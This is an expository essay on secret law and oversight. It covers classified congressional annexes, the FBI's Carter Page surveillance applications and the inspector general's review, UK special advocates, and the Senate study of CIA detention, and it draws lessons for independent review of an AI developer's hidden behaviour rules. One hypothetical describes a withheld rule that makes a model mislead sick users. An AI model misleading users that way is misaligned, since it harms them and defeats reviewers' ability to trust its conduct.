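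The House and Senate committees each write an annex to their own version of the bill and then negotiate a final one, so agencies could receive three secret texts with conflicting directions. The committees settled this for 2026 in a public document, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*. Under it, the final annex supersedes all classified directions on programmes in the schedule from the two earlier annexes. Outsiders therefore know which annex applies to those programmes, even though they cannot read any of the three.

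Congress also limited the legal effect of the secret figures. Under section 6301, authorising money for an activity does not make the activity legal if the Constitution or other laws do not already permit it.

### Whether the rest of the annex is law

Aftergood argued in May 2015 that the annexes "appear to constitute secret law in a strict sense", because Congress uses them to set up programmes, allocate money and impose prohibitions without telling the public. The Senate committee had similarly declared in 1977 that its first classified report would "have the force of a Senate authorization bill".

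Robert Litt, then general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence, disagreed in a letter published in Secrecy News' *ODNI* (2015). He argued that only the schedule has the force of law, because the act incorporates only that part of the annex. In his view, the rest has the same status as any other committee report. Agencies would normally follow it out of comity, the respect one branch of government shows another, but the law does not require them to.

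Aftergood accepted the correction. An intelligence committee staff member also thought Litt was technically right, but doubted that it mattered much. Congress approves the whole text, the President receives it at signing, and the committees consider it "binding in practical terms". The staff member added that the executive branch does follow the annexes.

Litt's reading fits the intelligence acts. In their 2026 statement, the committees still gave only the schedule "the status of law" and described the annex as adding detail. But other laws have gone further. In *Classified Legislation*, law professor Dakota Rudesill (2016) studied references to classified documents in public laws and reports, and found that Congress had incorporated entire classified documents into its defence authorisation acts for 1991–2002 and its defence appropriations acts for 1991–1995. Whether a secret direction is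 law therefore depends on the exact wording of the public act.

Even clear wording may not settle whether a classified annex has legal force. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass a bill and present it to the President before it becomes law. Rudesill notes that the President signs the bill but not the annex, so any legal force the annex has comes from the public sentence that refers to it.

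The staff member's claim about obedience is harder to check, because outsiders cannot see the directions or the agencies' responses. Agencies do not always comply even with public law. The 2025 act required the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. A year later the committees complained in their public statement that the group did not exist and that the agencies had not responded to repeated inquiries. If Congress had put this duty in an annex, the public would probably not have learned of the failure.

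An AI developer's internal handbook could be binding in practice in the same way, if staff train the model on examples written to fit it. A reviewer should therefore ask for all the guidance staff use, whatever the company calls it.

### Counting laws that nobody outside can read

Rudesill could not read the classified annexes, so the study counts Congress's public references to them. Over 36 years Congress wrote 124 provisions, in 68 public laws, that could reasonably be read as giving legal force to a classified document. About half incorporated such a document fully or in part. Others placed conditions on money or required a particular programme to follow the annex. By the time of the study, congressional committees had also written at least 271 reports with classified additions since 1977.

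Congress wrote more of these provisions between 2011 and 2015 than between 1977 and 1992, although it was passing fewer laws overall. Both parties used them.

The count is good evidence that Congress regularly makes law this way, but it does not measure how much secret law exists because, as Rudesill points out, an annex could be two pages long or 200. The count also depends on a judgement about which phrases give an annex legal force, and Litt might have judged some cases differently.

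Some public references reveal that the annex contains an important decision. In 2003 Congress closed Total Information Awareness, a controversial Pentagon project to search data about people in the United States. In the same law it provided for a new counter-terrorism programme "described in the Classified Annex". Readers could tell that the project was being replaced, but not how different the replacement was.

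Before the 1970s, Congress passed vaguely worded public laws and explained what it wanted in sealed letters to the agencies. Congress wanted firmer control after its investigations exposed abuses by the intelligence services. Rudesill does not regard the drafters of the annexes as sinister, and in an article for Just Security he calls it ironic that secret law arose in Congress as a way to restrain the national security agencies. Without annexes, Congress would have to publish sensitive details or give the agencies more freedom.

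Rudesill's remedies would keep secret law but put limits on it:

- Public law should prevail over secret law, which should not give the government more power than people would expect from reading the public law.
- Congress should never create secret crimes or impose secret duties on the public.
- The government should announce that a secret law exists and explain its legal basis as fully as it safely can.
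- Secret laws should expire or become public after a set time. A brief that Rudesill wrote for the Scholars Strategy Network (2016) suggests four years.
- Each branch of government should have its own review process, and Congress should have access to all secret law.

In Rudesill's view, Congress already does well at announcing that the annexes exist, because the sentences that refer to them are public. It does worse on expiry, since the laws do not require anyone to review the annexes for release. Four years would be much too long for an AI behaviour specification, which a developer may revise several times a year. A reviewer could instead check with each new edition whether every redaction is still needed.

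### The drone programme

Legislators can use a classified annex to influence major policy decisions. In 2013 President Obama suggested that control of the CIA's drone programme could move to the Department of Defense. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, opposed the move and reportedly added a classified amendment to a spending bill to discourage it. Greg Miller of the *Washington Post* revealed the amendment in January 2014, according to Secrecy News.

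The amendment's legal force depends on its wording, which is still secret. Outsiders know roughly what Feinstein wanted, but not whether Congress made it law. If the amendment limited the money available for the transfer, and the public law incorporated the annex's budget figures, the limit was binding. If it only urged the administration to leave the programme where it was, then in Litt's view it was a strong request from the people who controlled the budget.

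There were good reasons to keep the programme's targets, bases and sources secret. Those reasons applied less clearly to the choice of agency to run it, which the President had already raised in public. Congress might have been able to publish a sentence restricting the transfer and keep the operational details in the annex, but this could have officially acknowledged a CIA role that the government still treated as classified.

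A developer might likewise have good reason to hide the technical details of its work for a government customer, but not the rule about whose orders the model follows when that customer and the developer disagree.

### Who may read an annex, and who does

Many people in government may read the annex. Under the 2026 act, the schedule goes to the President and to the appropriations committees of both chambers, and the President distributes the relevant parts within the executive branch. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), any senator may read the annex to the next bill under the committee's rules. The same report gives the only large figure that the public receives, a total request of $81.9 billion for the national intelligence programme.

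Few members have used this access. The best figures come from 2006, when the House passed that year's intelligence bill by 327 votes to 96. *Classified intelligence bills often are unread* (Milligan 2006, *Boston Globe*) reported that nearly all members had voted without reading the secret parts. A committee spokesman said that only about a dozen had booked a time to read them (quoted in Reason's *Congressional Oversight for Some, Miniature American Flags for Others*), which is about 3% of the House. Most members who replied to a *Globe* survey said they did not usually read the classified sections.

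The figure is 20 years old and presumably leaves out the intelligence committee's own members, who had worked on the bill. Rudesill wrote in 2016 that few members accepted the invitation to read the annexes, but gave no number.

To read the annex, a House member had to make an appointment, go to a secure room without aides and agree not to discuss the contents, according to *Psst, It's Classified. Don't Read It Before You Vote*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Some members avoided reading it so that they could keep debating freely without worrying that they would mention a secret by accident. Representative Russ Carnahan said, "It's a trap." An intelligence committee can vote to disclose classified material, subject to objection by the President, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) explains, but a single member cannot.

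The 327 votes therefore show that most members trusted the committee, not that they had judged the secret provisions acceptable. The committee's members had read the text, but they had also helped write it, so they could not review it independently.

An AI company could give the same false comfort by announcing that its whole board had access to the hidden rules. A certificate should name the people who read the rules, and state how long they had and whether they could bring expert help. Reviewers also need to know before they start what they may report. Otherwise, like members of the House, they may have to choose between reading the text and being able to talk about the subject.

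### Annexes to presidential documents

Presidents also attach classified annexes to their directives, and for years Congress had no general right to receive them promptly. Under a 2017 provision of the U.S. Code, when a president issued a new policy document that gave the intelligence agencies tasks, the Director of National Intelligence had to notify the intelligence committees within 15 days. The director had to summarise the document's subject but did not have to hand over the document.

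Congress strengthened the duty in December 2022. The President must now send the committees the full document and any classified annex within seven days of issuing or amending it, if either one directs or restricts an intelligence agency. The defence spending subcommittees also receive copies. Congress also demanded every such document and annex already in force, according to the U.S. Code. This was important because someone who receives only a summary has to trust its author to mention whatever matters.

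In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25. The White House (2024) disclosed in the public text that the memorandum had a classified annex covering further sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

President Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The new memorandum rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" but does not name the old annex. The annex was probably rescinded too, but readers have to infer this.

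The new memorandum also provides for a classified annex of its own within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The only public description of its subject is "sensitive national security issues", so the public knows less about it than about the 2024 annex. Public reports do not show whether the administration has issued it. If the 2024 annex lapsed in June, the agencies may have spent the summer without secret guidance of this kind, or may have kept following the old guidance informally.

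The delay also exposes a possible gap in the 2022 law. The seven-day deadline runs from the date the President issues or amends a document, and Congress did not say what happens when an annex follows months later. The natural reading is that a late annex amends the memorandum and starts a new deadline, but a President who wanted to keep the annex from the committees could argue otherwise.

### What a developer should publish about a secret annex

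A developer that keeps some behaviour rules in a secret annex should say in its public specification that the annex exists. It should also identify the version in force and explain which text prevails if the two conflict. Congress does the first every year, and the committees' 2026 statement is a good model for the second. The AI memoranda show how uncertain readers become when an annex has no name or date and its replacement has not appeared.

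Larch, the fictional developer, could write: "This specification has one unpublished annex, version 4, adopted on 2 March. It contains 30 rules and replaces all earlier versions." A reviewer could then certify that they had read version 4, and readers would know the certificate did not cover version 5. The developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the annex so nobody could swap the text unnoticed.

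The rule for conflicts between public and withheld text needs more care. Anthropic's constitution prevails over the company's other guidance, while OpenAI's "detailed policies" can rank equally with the Model Spec. If the public text always prevailed, it could override legitimate withheld rules, such as a ban on explaining dangerous syntheses when the public text includes a promise to discuss chemistry freely.

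Larch could avoid this by publishing limits on what the annex can do. For example, it could let the annex add refusals in named fields such as chemical weapons, but not let it permit anything the public text forbids, change whose instructions the model follows or favour Larch's own interests. Section 6301 of the intelligence act is a narrower rule of the same kind, under which funding an activity through the secret schedule does not make it lawful. A reviewer could then check each hidden rule against the published limits and report any that went beyond them.

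## The Carter Page surveillance applications: a secret court and an inspector general

A reviewer who checks hidden rules against published limits can check only the rules the developer hands over. Judges on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court have a similar problem, because they normally hear only from the government when they rule on secret requests to spy on people. In 2016 and 2017 four of these judges approved surveillance of Carter Page, a foreign policy adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI's applications left out much of what it knew in Page's favour. The Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, uncovered the omissions because his office could read the FBI's files.

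### A court that hears one side

Congress created the court in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. To wiretap or search someone under the Act, the government must show *probable cause*, a reasonable basis for believing that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government can apply to renew it.

Everyone involved in preparing a surveillance application works for the government. An FBI case agent first sets out the facts in a request form, which the agent's superiors and FBI lawyers approve. A lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence then drafts the application and answers any questions from the court. The director or deputy director of the FBI certifies it, and the Attorney General or a senior deputy approves it.

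Police also apply for ordinary search warrants without the suspect present, but the suspect can often challenge the warrant later. FISA orders have generally escaped such challenges, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). A mistake in an application may therefore never come to light.

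The government owes the court a *duty of candour* because no opposing party is there to challenge its application. It must tell the judges every material fact, including facts that weaken its case. FBI policy treats a fact as material if it is relevant to probable cause.

The FBI also has its own accuracy check, the Woods Procedures, which it adopted in 2001 after the court raised concerns about errors in 75 counterterrorism applications. Applications must be "scrupulously accurate". The case agent compiles a *Woods file* containing supporting documents for every factual statement in the application. A supervisor reviews the file and signs a form confirming that each statement has support. When the FBI seeks a renewal, the agent must verify the old statements again.

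This check has two gaps. If an application repeats an informant's claim, the file has to show only that the informant made the claim, not that it is true. The file also covers only what is in the application, so an agent could document every sentence and still leave out a fact that would have changed the judge's mind.

### What the FBI left out

In July 2016 the FBI began investigating whether people connected with Trump's campaign were coordinating with Russia. Agents considered surveilling Page in August, but government lawyers wanted more evidence. On 19 September the agents received reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whom a Washington research firm had hired to look into Trump's ties to Russia. The reports alleged that Page had secretly met senior Russians and acted as a go-between for the campaign. The agents revived their request the same day. The court approved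 it on 21 October, and three other judges renewed the order in January, April and June 2017.

DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) found 17 significant errors and omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals.

One omission concerned Page's dealings with another US government agency, which had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. Page had told the agency about meetings with Russian intelligence officers, and an employee there thought he had been candid about his contact with one of them. The FBI cited contact with the same officer as a reason to suspect Page, but did not tell the court that Page had reported it to the US government. The agency had told the FBI about the relationship in August 2016. When the Justice Department lawyer drafting the application asked about it, the case agent replied that it was "dated" and "outside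 scope".

The question came up again in 2017, when Page told reporters that he had helped US agencies. The FBI agent due to swear to the third renewal wanted a definite answer, so an FBI lawyer asked the other agency. Its liaison officer replied that, as far as they could recall, Page had a past or current relationship with the agency, and referred the lawyer to the August 2016 information. The FBI lawyer forwarded the unaltered reply to the Justice Department lawyer, who saw no need to take the matter further. The FBI lawyer then inserted the words "not a source" into the reply and sent the altered version to the agent, who relied on it and signed.

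The FBI also exaggerated Steele's record. It told the court that Steele's earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". The agent who handled Steele told the inspector general that most of it had not been corroborated and none of it had been used in a criminal case. FBI rules required this agent to approve the description of Steele, but the team never got that approval. The Woods Procedures would have caught the error if the team had followed them.

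They might not have caught one of the most serious omissions. Steele had relied on a main source who gathered claims from a network of people. In an FBI interview, this source contradicted key allegations in the applications. In the last two renewals, the FBI told the court only that it had met the source in an effort to corroborate Steele's reporting and had found the source "truthful and cooperative". A judge would naturally assume that the source had backed Steele up. An agent could easily have documented that statement, because the FBI had held the interview and formed that opinion.

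The Justice Department was also misled. In July 2018 it defended the applications in a letter to the court, citing the interview as additional corroboration. It learned about the contradictions from the inspector general.

DOJ OIG concluded that the errors together made the evidence for probable cause look stronger than it was, but declined to speculate on whether the judges would have refused the orders if they had known everything. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information* (2020), the Justice Department later accepted that it had lacked probable cause by the time of the last two applications, "if not earlier", but took no position on whether the first two orders were valid.

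### Why the inspector general could see more

More people than usual read the first Page application, including several senior Justice Department officials. The extra readers relied on the same FBI team for their facts, so most of them could not tell what was missing.

Lawyers' questions helped a little. Stuart Evans, a senior Department lawyer, kept asking whether Steele's research had a political sponsor. As a result, the application included a footnote saying that the person who hired Steele was probably looking for material to discredit Trump's campaign. But the lawyer who asked about the other agency received a misleading answer. The judges could have asked both questions but could not have searched the FBI's files to check the answers.

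The office of the inspector general, Michael Horowitz, examined more than a million documents and conducted over 170 interviews with more than 100 witnesses. Investigators could therefore compare the applications with the August 2016 information, Page's recorded denials to an informant, and what Steele's source had told the FBI. They could also compare the altered email with the original.

Even so, the office could not find out everything. Two witnesses outside the Department refused to be interviewed, and the office could not compel them. It generally did not seek records from other agencies unless the FBI had received them. James Comey, the former FBI director, no longer had a security clearance, so investigators could not use classified documents to refresh his memory. The office did have far more time than the judges, who had to rule before the surveillance could start or continue. It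 published its report more than two years after the last order expired.

Horowitz's office wrote that it had found no "documentary or testimonial evidence" that political bias influenced the decision to seek surveillance. This is narrower than saying there was no bias, and the office added that it had not received satisfactory explanations for the errors. It also asked whether officials had followed the rules, not whether it would have made the same choices. A reviewer certifying a behaviour specification could usefully follow this approach by stating what they looked for and where.

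An AI company's equivalent of the FBI's files would be its drafts, staff messages and training records. Suppose Larch shows its reviewer all thirty hidden rules but withholds a memo in which its own researchers warn that rule 12 causes the model to mislead sick users. The reviewer would have the complete specification but would not know about its most serious reported problem.

### Checking 29 more applications

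The inspector general next examined whether the Page case was an exception. Auditors visited eight FBI field offices and selected 29 applications for surveillance or searches of Americans. Those offices had submitted more than 700 of the 3,399 such applications made nationally in the five years to September 2019. The auditors picked a varied set of cases rather than a random one (a *judgmental sample*), so nobody can project its error rate onto the other applications.

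The auditors compared each application with its Woods file. They did not look for support elsewhere in the FBI's records, search for omitted facts, or judge whether an error was material.

The FBI could not find the original file for four of the 29 applications. The auditors found problems in all of the other 25, averaging about 20 per application. The FBI and the Department then found supporting documents for many of the disputed statements. They eventually reported to the court 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. The auditors counted another 209 statements that turned out to have supporting documents, but those documents were missing from the Woods file.

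| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 4 | The FBI reported a target's support for an organisation, but not that the target had made the remarks to provoke law enforcement |
| Differs from the source document | 93 | The FBI said a target had returned from a country of concern, but the file named a country on another continent |
| Wrong date | 42 | The FBI dated a review of records to November 2015 instead of July 2015 |
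| Typographical | 38 | The FBI quoted "will be ready" where the original had "I'll be ready" |
| No supporting document | 17 | The FBI said a source's information came from a relative of the target, but the file did not mention the relative |
| Wrong source of information | 15 | The FBI credited a search of social media for something an informant had said |

The Justice Department's *Supplemental Response to the Court's Order Dated April 3, 2020* (2020), filed that July, reported two material errors and 201 others, and said that neither material error had invalidated an order. By October the number of material errors had risen to four, and the Department still maintained that none of the errors undermined probable cause.

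The Department had a reasonable case. By the FBI's count, the first 14 applications contained about 2,651 factual statements, of which it flagged 64, or 2.4%. Many of the mistakes were trivial. However, the Office of Intelligence, which had drafted the applications, decided which errors were material. Some of its decisions are debatable. For example, it classed the error that placed a trip on the wrong continent as non-material, though a reader might well be more suspicious of someone returning from a hostile country.

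The 2.4% figure also covers only statements that the FBI included. Nobody had systematically searched the case files for omissions, so the audit could not show how often the FBI had repeated the worst failure of the Page case.

Some FBI staff thought the auditors were too concerned with minor details. One field office complained about having to produce "picture perfect Woods binders" that supported even unimportant facts. The complaint had some merit, because documenting a harmless date takes time that staff could spend looking for evidence that might clear the target. But field staff were poor judges of their own mistakes. In 30 cases they insisted that a statement was not an error, and the Office of Intelligence later decided that it was. One field office dismissed a problem as "subjective" and immaterial, but it turned out to be a material omission.

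The auditors looked at 34 reports from earlier reviews by FBI and Department lawyers. These reports listed about 390 problems and classed none as material. The Office of Intelligence had been telling field offices in advance which applications it would review, but has since said it will stop.

Because files were missing from the auditors' sample, the FBI checked its records for more than 7,000 applications. It found at least 183 with a missing or incomplete Woods file, or about 2.6%. In the auditors' sample, 14% of the original files were missing. Projecting from that small judgmental sample would therefore have been misleading, although 183 is a minimum figure.

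The FBI then told the court that it had "accounted for" all its Woods files. An FBI official told the auditors that this included files that field offices had only just rebuilt. The court did not learn how many files had been rebuilt. This is another reason for a certificate to include the number of errors a reviewer finds before the developer corrects them.

### What the court changed

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's main response to the Page findings was its March 2020 opinion, *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*. The court had little doubt that the government had breached its duty of candour. It said omissions of material fact were the most common problem and among the most serious. It also criticised the Justice Department lawyer, who had received unfavourable documents and failed to follow up the question about the other agency.

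From 9 March 2020 the court required two new statements in applications for surveillance and searches. The Department's lawyer must say that, as far as they know, the application fairly describes any information that could cast reasonable doubt on its facts, on the FBI's assessments or on the case for surveillance. The FBI official who swears to the facts must attest that the FBI has told the Department about all such information. The court also barred staff who were under disciplinary or criminal review over earlier applications from working on new ones.

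A signature makes a named person responsible for disclosing a hidden fact, though it does not itself reveal the fact. The person who signs has to be someone who would know such facts. FBI headquarters staff used to swear to applications, although they typically lacked detailed knowledge of the case. In July 2021 the FBI gave the job to field agents. An AI company's statement to its reviewer should likewise come from the people who write the rules and run the training, and it should cover doubts about the rules as well as their text.

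In April 2020, after the inspector general's first findings on the 29 applications, Judge James Boasberg wrote that none of them had a Woods file that supported every fact in the application, as such files are meant to do. The court then ordered an assessment of every application in the sample and regular progress reports on the missing files, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*.

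In May 2020 the Office of Intelligence began *completeness reviews*, which look for material facts that the FBI left out of an application. They take much longer than checking statements against a file, so the office does them only on a sample. For a reviewer of AI rules, a few thorough searches of the company's records at unpredictable times might be more useful than a quick look at everything.

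### The powers and limits of an inspector general

The Inspector General Act of 1978 placed inspectors general inside federal agencies. Each investigates its own agency and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. An inspector general has a legal right to see the agency's records, whereas an outside reviewer of an AI company sees only what the company agrees to show.

Agencies have disputed this right of access. From 2010 the FBI resisted giving the Justice Department's inspector general certain records, such as grand jury and wiretap material, without approval from senior officials. Congress strengthened the right in 2016. The Attorney General can still block some of the inspector general's reviews that involve intelligence or current criminal cases, but must explain the decision in writing, and Congress receives the explanation.

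An inspector general can write a full classified report for officials and a redacted one for the public, and the redactions can hide part of a finding. The public summary of December 2019 listed seven errors in the first Page application, with part of one blacked out. Readers could see that the FBI had not told the court about Steele's own doubts about a key source, whom he called a "boaster". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes the fuller text, which discloses that the FBI had opened a counterintelligence investigation of that source a few days before it filed the application. The redaction was material because the hidden fact made the omission look considerably worse.

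Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. They learned of it in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", and their agencies cut off their access to buildings and computers. The law required the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason for each dismissal.

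Eight of them sued in February 2025. In September, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the President had violated the Act but refused to reinstate them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, she reasoned that the President could give the proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later, and that missing that much work was not the kind of irreparable harm that justifies reinstatement. Reyes left the other claims undecided pending the Supreme Court's review of *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about whether the President could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission without good cause. The Clearinghouse still listed the lawsuit as ongoing in July 2026.

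The ruling shows that the notice requirement gives an inspector general little job security. Its main value is that it requires the President to explain a dismissal to Congress beforehand, which did not happen here. An AI company could end a reviewer's contract just as abruptly. To discourage this, the contract could require the company to announce the dismissal and its reasons in advance, and let the reviewer publish a final statement.

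### A cleared adviser for the court

An inspector general usually reviews a decision after it has been made. Another remedy is to let the judge hear from a second person before ruling, someone cleared to read the secret material.

The surveillance court has had a pool of outside advisers, called *amici curiae* or friends of the court, since 2015. In January 2020 it chose one of them, David Kris, to assess the FBI's plans for reform. Kris had once led the Justice Department division that files the applications, so he knew the system well but was not a complete outsider.

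Kris told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the plans were on the right track but insufficient. He proposed that field agents swear to applications, and that the Department be unpredictable in choosing cases for in-depth review, so that any agent might expect one. The government accepted the first proposal and agreed to add reviews for omissions. The court noted that the government did not respond to his suggestion to also increase the number of standard accuracy checks.

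Kris improved the reforms, but an adviser might not have prevented the original errors. An adviser might have asked who was paying Steele and what his main source had told the FBI. But an adviser who saw only the application would have depended on the FBI for the answers, as the judges did. The adviser also assists the court and does not represent the target, who could supply facts that neither the adviser nor the court knows.

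### Special advocates and the gist of a case

Britain has a system that comes closer to providing an opponent. In a *closed material procedure*, the government can rely on evidence without showing it to the other party. A *special advocate*, a lawyer with security clearance, reads the evidence and represents the excluded party's interests. The advocate can argue that the government should disclose more and challenge the evidence that stays secret.

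Once special advocates have read the secret evidence, they generally cannot discuss the case with the person they represent unless the court allows it, so they may never learn of facts that would rebut the evidence. Suppose the government secretly alleges that a man visited a training camp in March 2004. He may have hospital records from that month, but he will not know to mention them, and his advocate cannot ask about them without permission.

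The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, addressed this problem in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009). The case concerned terrorism suspects under control orders, which imposed severe restrictions on them. The court held that the government must tell suspects enough about the allegations to let them give their special advocates effective instructions. Lawyers call this information the *gist*. If the government will not disclose the gist, it cannot rely decisively on secret evidence.

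The right to a gist does not extend to every case. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a Home Office employee suing for discrimination after losing his security clearance had no automatic right to one. Parliament extended closed procedures to ordinary civil cases in the Justice and Security Act 2013. A judge who lets the government withhold material under the Act must consider ordering a summary, but the summary must not include anything that would damage national security.

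Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan* explains that the Act lets material stay secret only if disclosing it would damage national security, and that the court must appoint a special advocate. Judges can also use closed procedures, under a separate power, when they review certain lower-court decisions that relied on secret material.

A redaction index could give the public something like a gist of each hidden rule. If Larch describes a rule only as "workplace policy", workers cannot tell that it affects them. If the entry reads "when the model reports a worker's conversation to an employer", a union could send the reviewer evidence and objections without seeing the exact wording. The surveillance court cannot give its targets even a vague summary, because it would warn them, but most AI behaviour rules do not have that problem.

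### The advocates' complaints

Special advocates have been among the strongest critics of the British system. According to the Law Gazette, 25 of them told the Attorney General in April 2024 that they would not accept new appointments until the government addressed the system's defects. Sixteen were King's Counsel, a rank for senior barristers.

Their complaints were largely practical. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a former judge, had reviewed the system in 2022 and recommended improvements. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) described poor support and facilities for the advocates, especially in Northern Ireland, and said the government had not consulted them about carrying out the recommendations. The government must also publish an annual report on its use of closed procedures, but the report for the year to June 2022 took more than 18 months to appear.

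The UK government replied to Ouseley in May 2024, arguing in *The Government response to the independent report* that closed procedures properly balance fair and open justice with national security. In *Washed-up* (2024), Angus McCullough, a leading special advocate, expressed "profound disappointment" that the government had rejected some important recommendations after such a long wait.

The annual reports are still slow to appear, though less so than before. The UK government's *Use of closed material procedure report* (2026), which covers the year to June 2025, came out on 4 June 2026, more than 11 months after the period ended.

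By then the advocates had a more serious grievance. Rachel Toney had acted as special advocate in a case brought by Abu Zubaydah, a Guantanamo Bay detainee who accused British intelligence of complicity in his torture. After that case settled in 2025, she did the same for another detainee, Abu Faraj Al-Libi, and used secret documents from the first case to argue successfully for more disclosure in the second. On 20 January 2026 government legal staff entered her office and took sensitive material, including legally privileged papers, from her safe, according to Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate*.

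The High Court judgment on the incident, *Al-Libi v Home Office* (Chamberlain, 2026), recorded that the incident had alarmed special advocates well beyond the case. The judge also held that the ordinary civil rules on disclosure apply to special advocates. Those rules generally restrict the use of one case's documents in another, so the government had a real legal question to raise. But it could have asked the court to decide it before its staff opened the safe.

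A reviewer who works for several AI companies could face the same dispute. After reading one developer's hidden rules, the reviewer would know what to look for at the next, and the first developer might object. The contract should state what the reviewer may carry over from one review to another and require that the reviewer's notes be kept where the developer cannot access them.

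## The Senate committee's study of CIA detention

When the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the CIA's secret prisons, the two agreed in writing that the agency would stay out of the committee's computer files, but CIA staff searched them anyway. The committee still produced an unusually detailed account of a secret programme, then spent eight months negotiating how much of the report's summary the public could read.

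### A reading room run by the CIA

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret. It subjected some of them to "enhanced interrogation techniques", including waterboarding and long periods without sleep, and told the rest of the government that these methods produced intelligence it could not get otherwise. Until September 2006 it briefed only the committee's chairman and vice chairman. Senator Rockefeller became vice chairman in 2003. In *Additional Views*, a set of senators' statements published with the study, he recalled that the CIA refused his requests for more information for years afterwards.

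In December 2007 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of early interrogations. The agency's director assured the committee that written cables described the sessions well enough, and let two committee staffers read them. The staffers reported that the CIA had treated detainees far more harshly than it had claimed. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study.

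The committee wanted the documents delivered to its own offices. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, offered instead to make them available at a building the agency leased in northern Virginia. Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, accepted on the condition that her staff have a separate computer network. CIA technicians could maintain the network but needed the committee's permission to tell their colleagues what was on it.

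Feinstein said in a March 2014 speech (Congressional Record, 2014) that CIA contractors read each of 6.2 million pages several times before the committee's staff could see them. The pages arrived without an index, so the staff asked for a search tool and copied anything important.

In May 2010 the staff noticed that some documents had disappeared. The CIA had removed about 870 in February and another 50 or so in May. Its personnel first denied this, then blamed contractors, and then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. The CIA eventually apologised. The White House separately withheld about 9,400 documents that the committee had requested, without formally claiming a right to do so, according to *SSCI Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (Udall, 2014). Udall, a Colorado senator, gave this speech the day after the summary came out.

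The committee could therefore vouch for what it had read, but could not confirm that it had read everything relevant. A reviewer who has to work on an AI developer's computers should record a cryptographic fingerprint of each file when it arrives and keep the list elsewhere.

### The search of the committee's computers

In 2010 the search tool found drafts of an internal CIA review that Panetta had commissioned. In them, CIA officers who had studied the same records as the committee acknowledged many of the same failings. The staff later lost access to most of the drafts.

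The drafts became important in June 2013, when the CIA's official response to the study disputed findings that its own officers had accepted. Committee staff then took a printed portion of the drafts to a safe in the Senate. The 2009 agreement required CIA reviewers to check documents before the documents left the building, but the staff skipped this step and blacked out the protected names themselves. Feinstein argued that this was within the spirit of the agreement and was necessary because the CIA had already destroyed tapes and removed files.

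In January 2014 CIA director John Brennan told Feinstein that agency personnel had searched the committee's computers to see whether it had the review. They had also searched the drive that held the committee's own drafts and messages. The CIA's acting general counsel then reported the committee's staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. He had been the chief lawyer for the unit that ran the detention programme, and the study mentioned him more than 1,600 times.

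Brennan did not answer the committee's questions, but the CIA's inspector general could investigate from inside the agency. He found that CIA employees had improperly entered the committee's computers, that the criminal complaint against committee staff had no basis, and that the CIA employees involved had shown a "lack of candor" when questioned. The public received a one-page summary of his findings. Brennan apologised, but Udall complained in December that nobody had been held to account.

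The agreement was clear, but the CIA ran the network and could break it.

### Who held the power to declassify

On 3 April 2014 the committee voted 11 to 3 to send the President a 480-page summary and 20 findings for declassification (Office of Sen. Dianne Feinstein, *Intelligence Committee Votes to Declassify Portions of CIA Study*, 2014). The full report, about 6,700 pages long, stayed classified. Feinstein feared that declassifying all of it would delay the summary too much.

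The committee could have voted to disclose the summary, but it chose to ask the President first. Feinstein and Udall wanted the White House to handle the redactions, but it gave the job to the CIA, so the agency under investigation made the first decision about what the public could read. The committee's main leverage was that it could refuse to publish the result.

In August the committee received a version with 15% of the text blacked out, which a CIA spokesman described as "85 percent unredacted" (The Intercept, 2014). Emptywheel's *The Most Transparent Admin Evah™ Boasts of Declassifying 6.2% of Torture Report* (2014) instead measured the visible text as a share of the full report, which gave 6.2%. Both the 85% and 6.2% figures are defensible, but neither shows whether the missing words mattered.

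The redactions mattered because they affected the evidence for the study's main argument, that the CIA had credited harsh interrogation with intelligence that came from elsewhere. Officials told the *Washington Post*, which Reason (2014) quotes, that the redactions removed evidence of those other sources, such as intercepted communications. Readers would have seen the committee's conclusion without much of its proof. Feinstein refused to publish the redacted study, saying that the redactions "eliminate or obscure key facts", in a statement reproduced in *Senator Feinstein* (Bennett, 2014). Her colleague Martin Heinrich compared the result to a novel with 15% of the words blacked out, according to The Nation's *Senators to Obama*.

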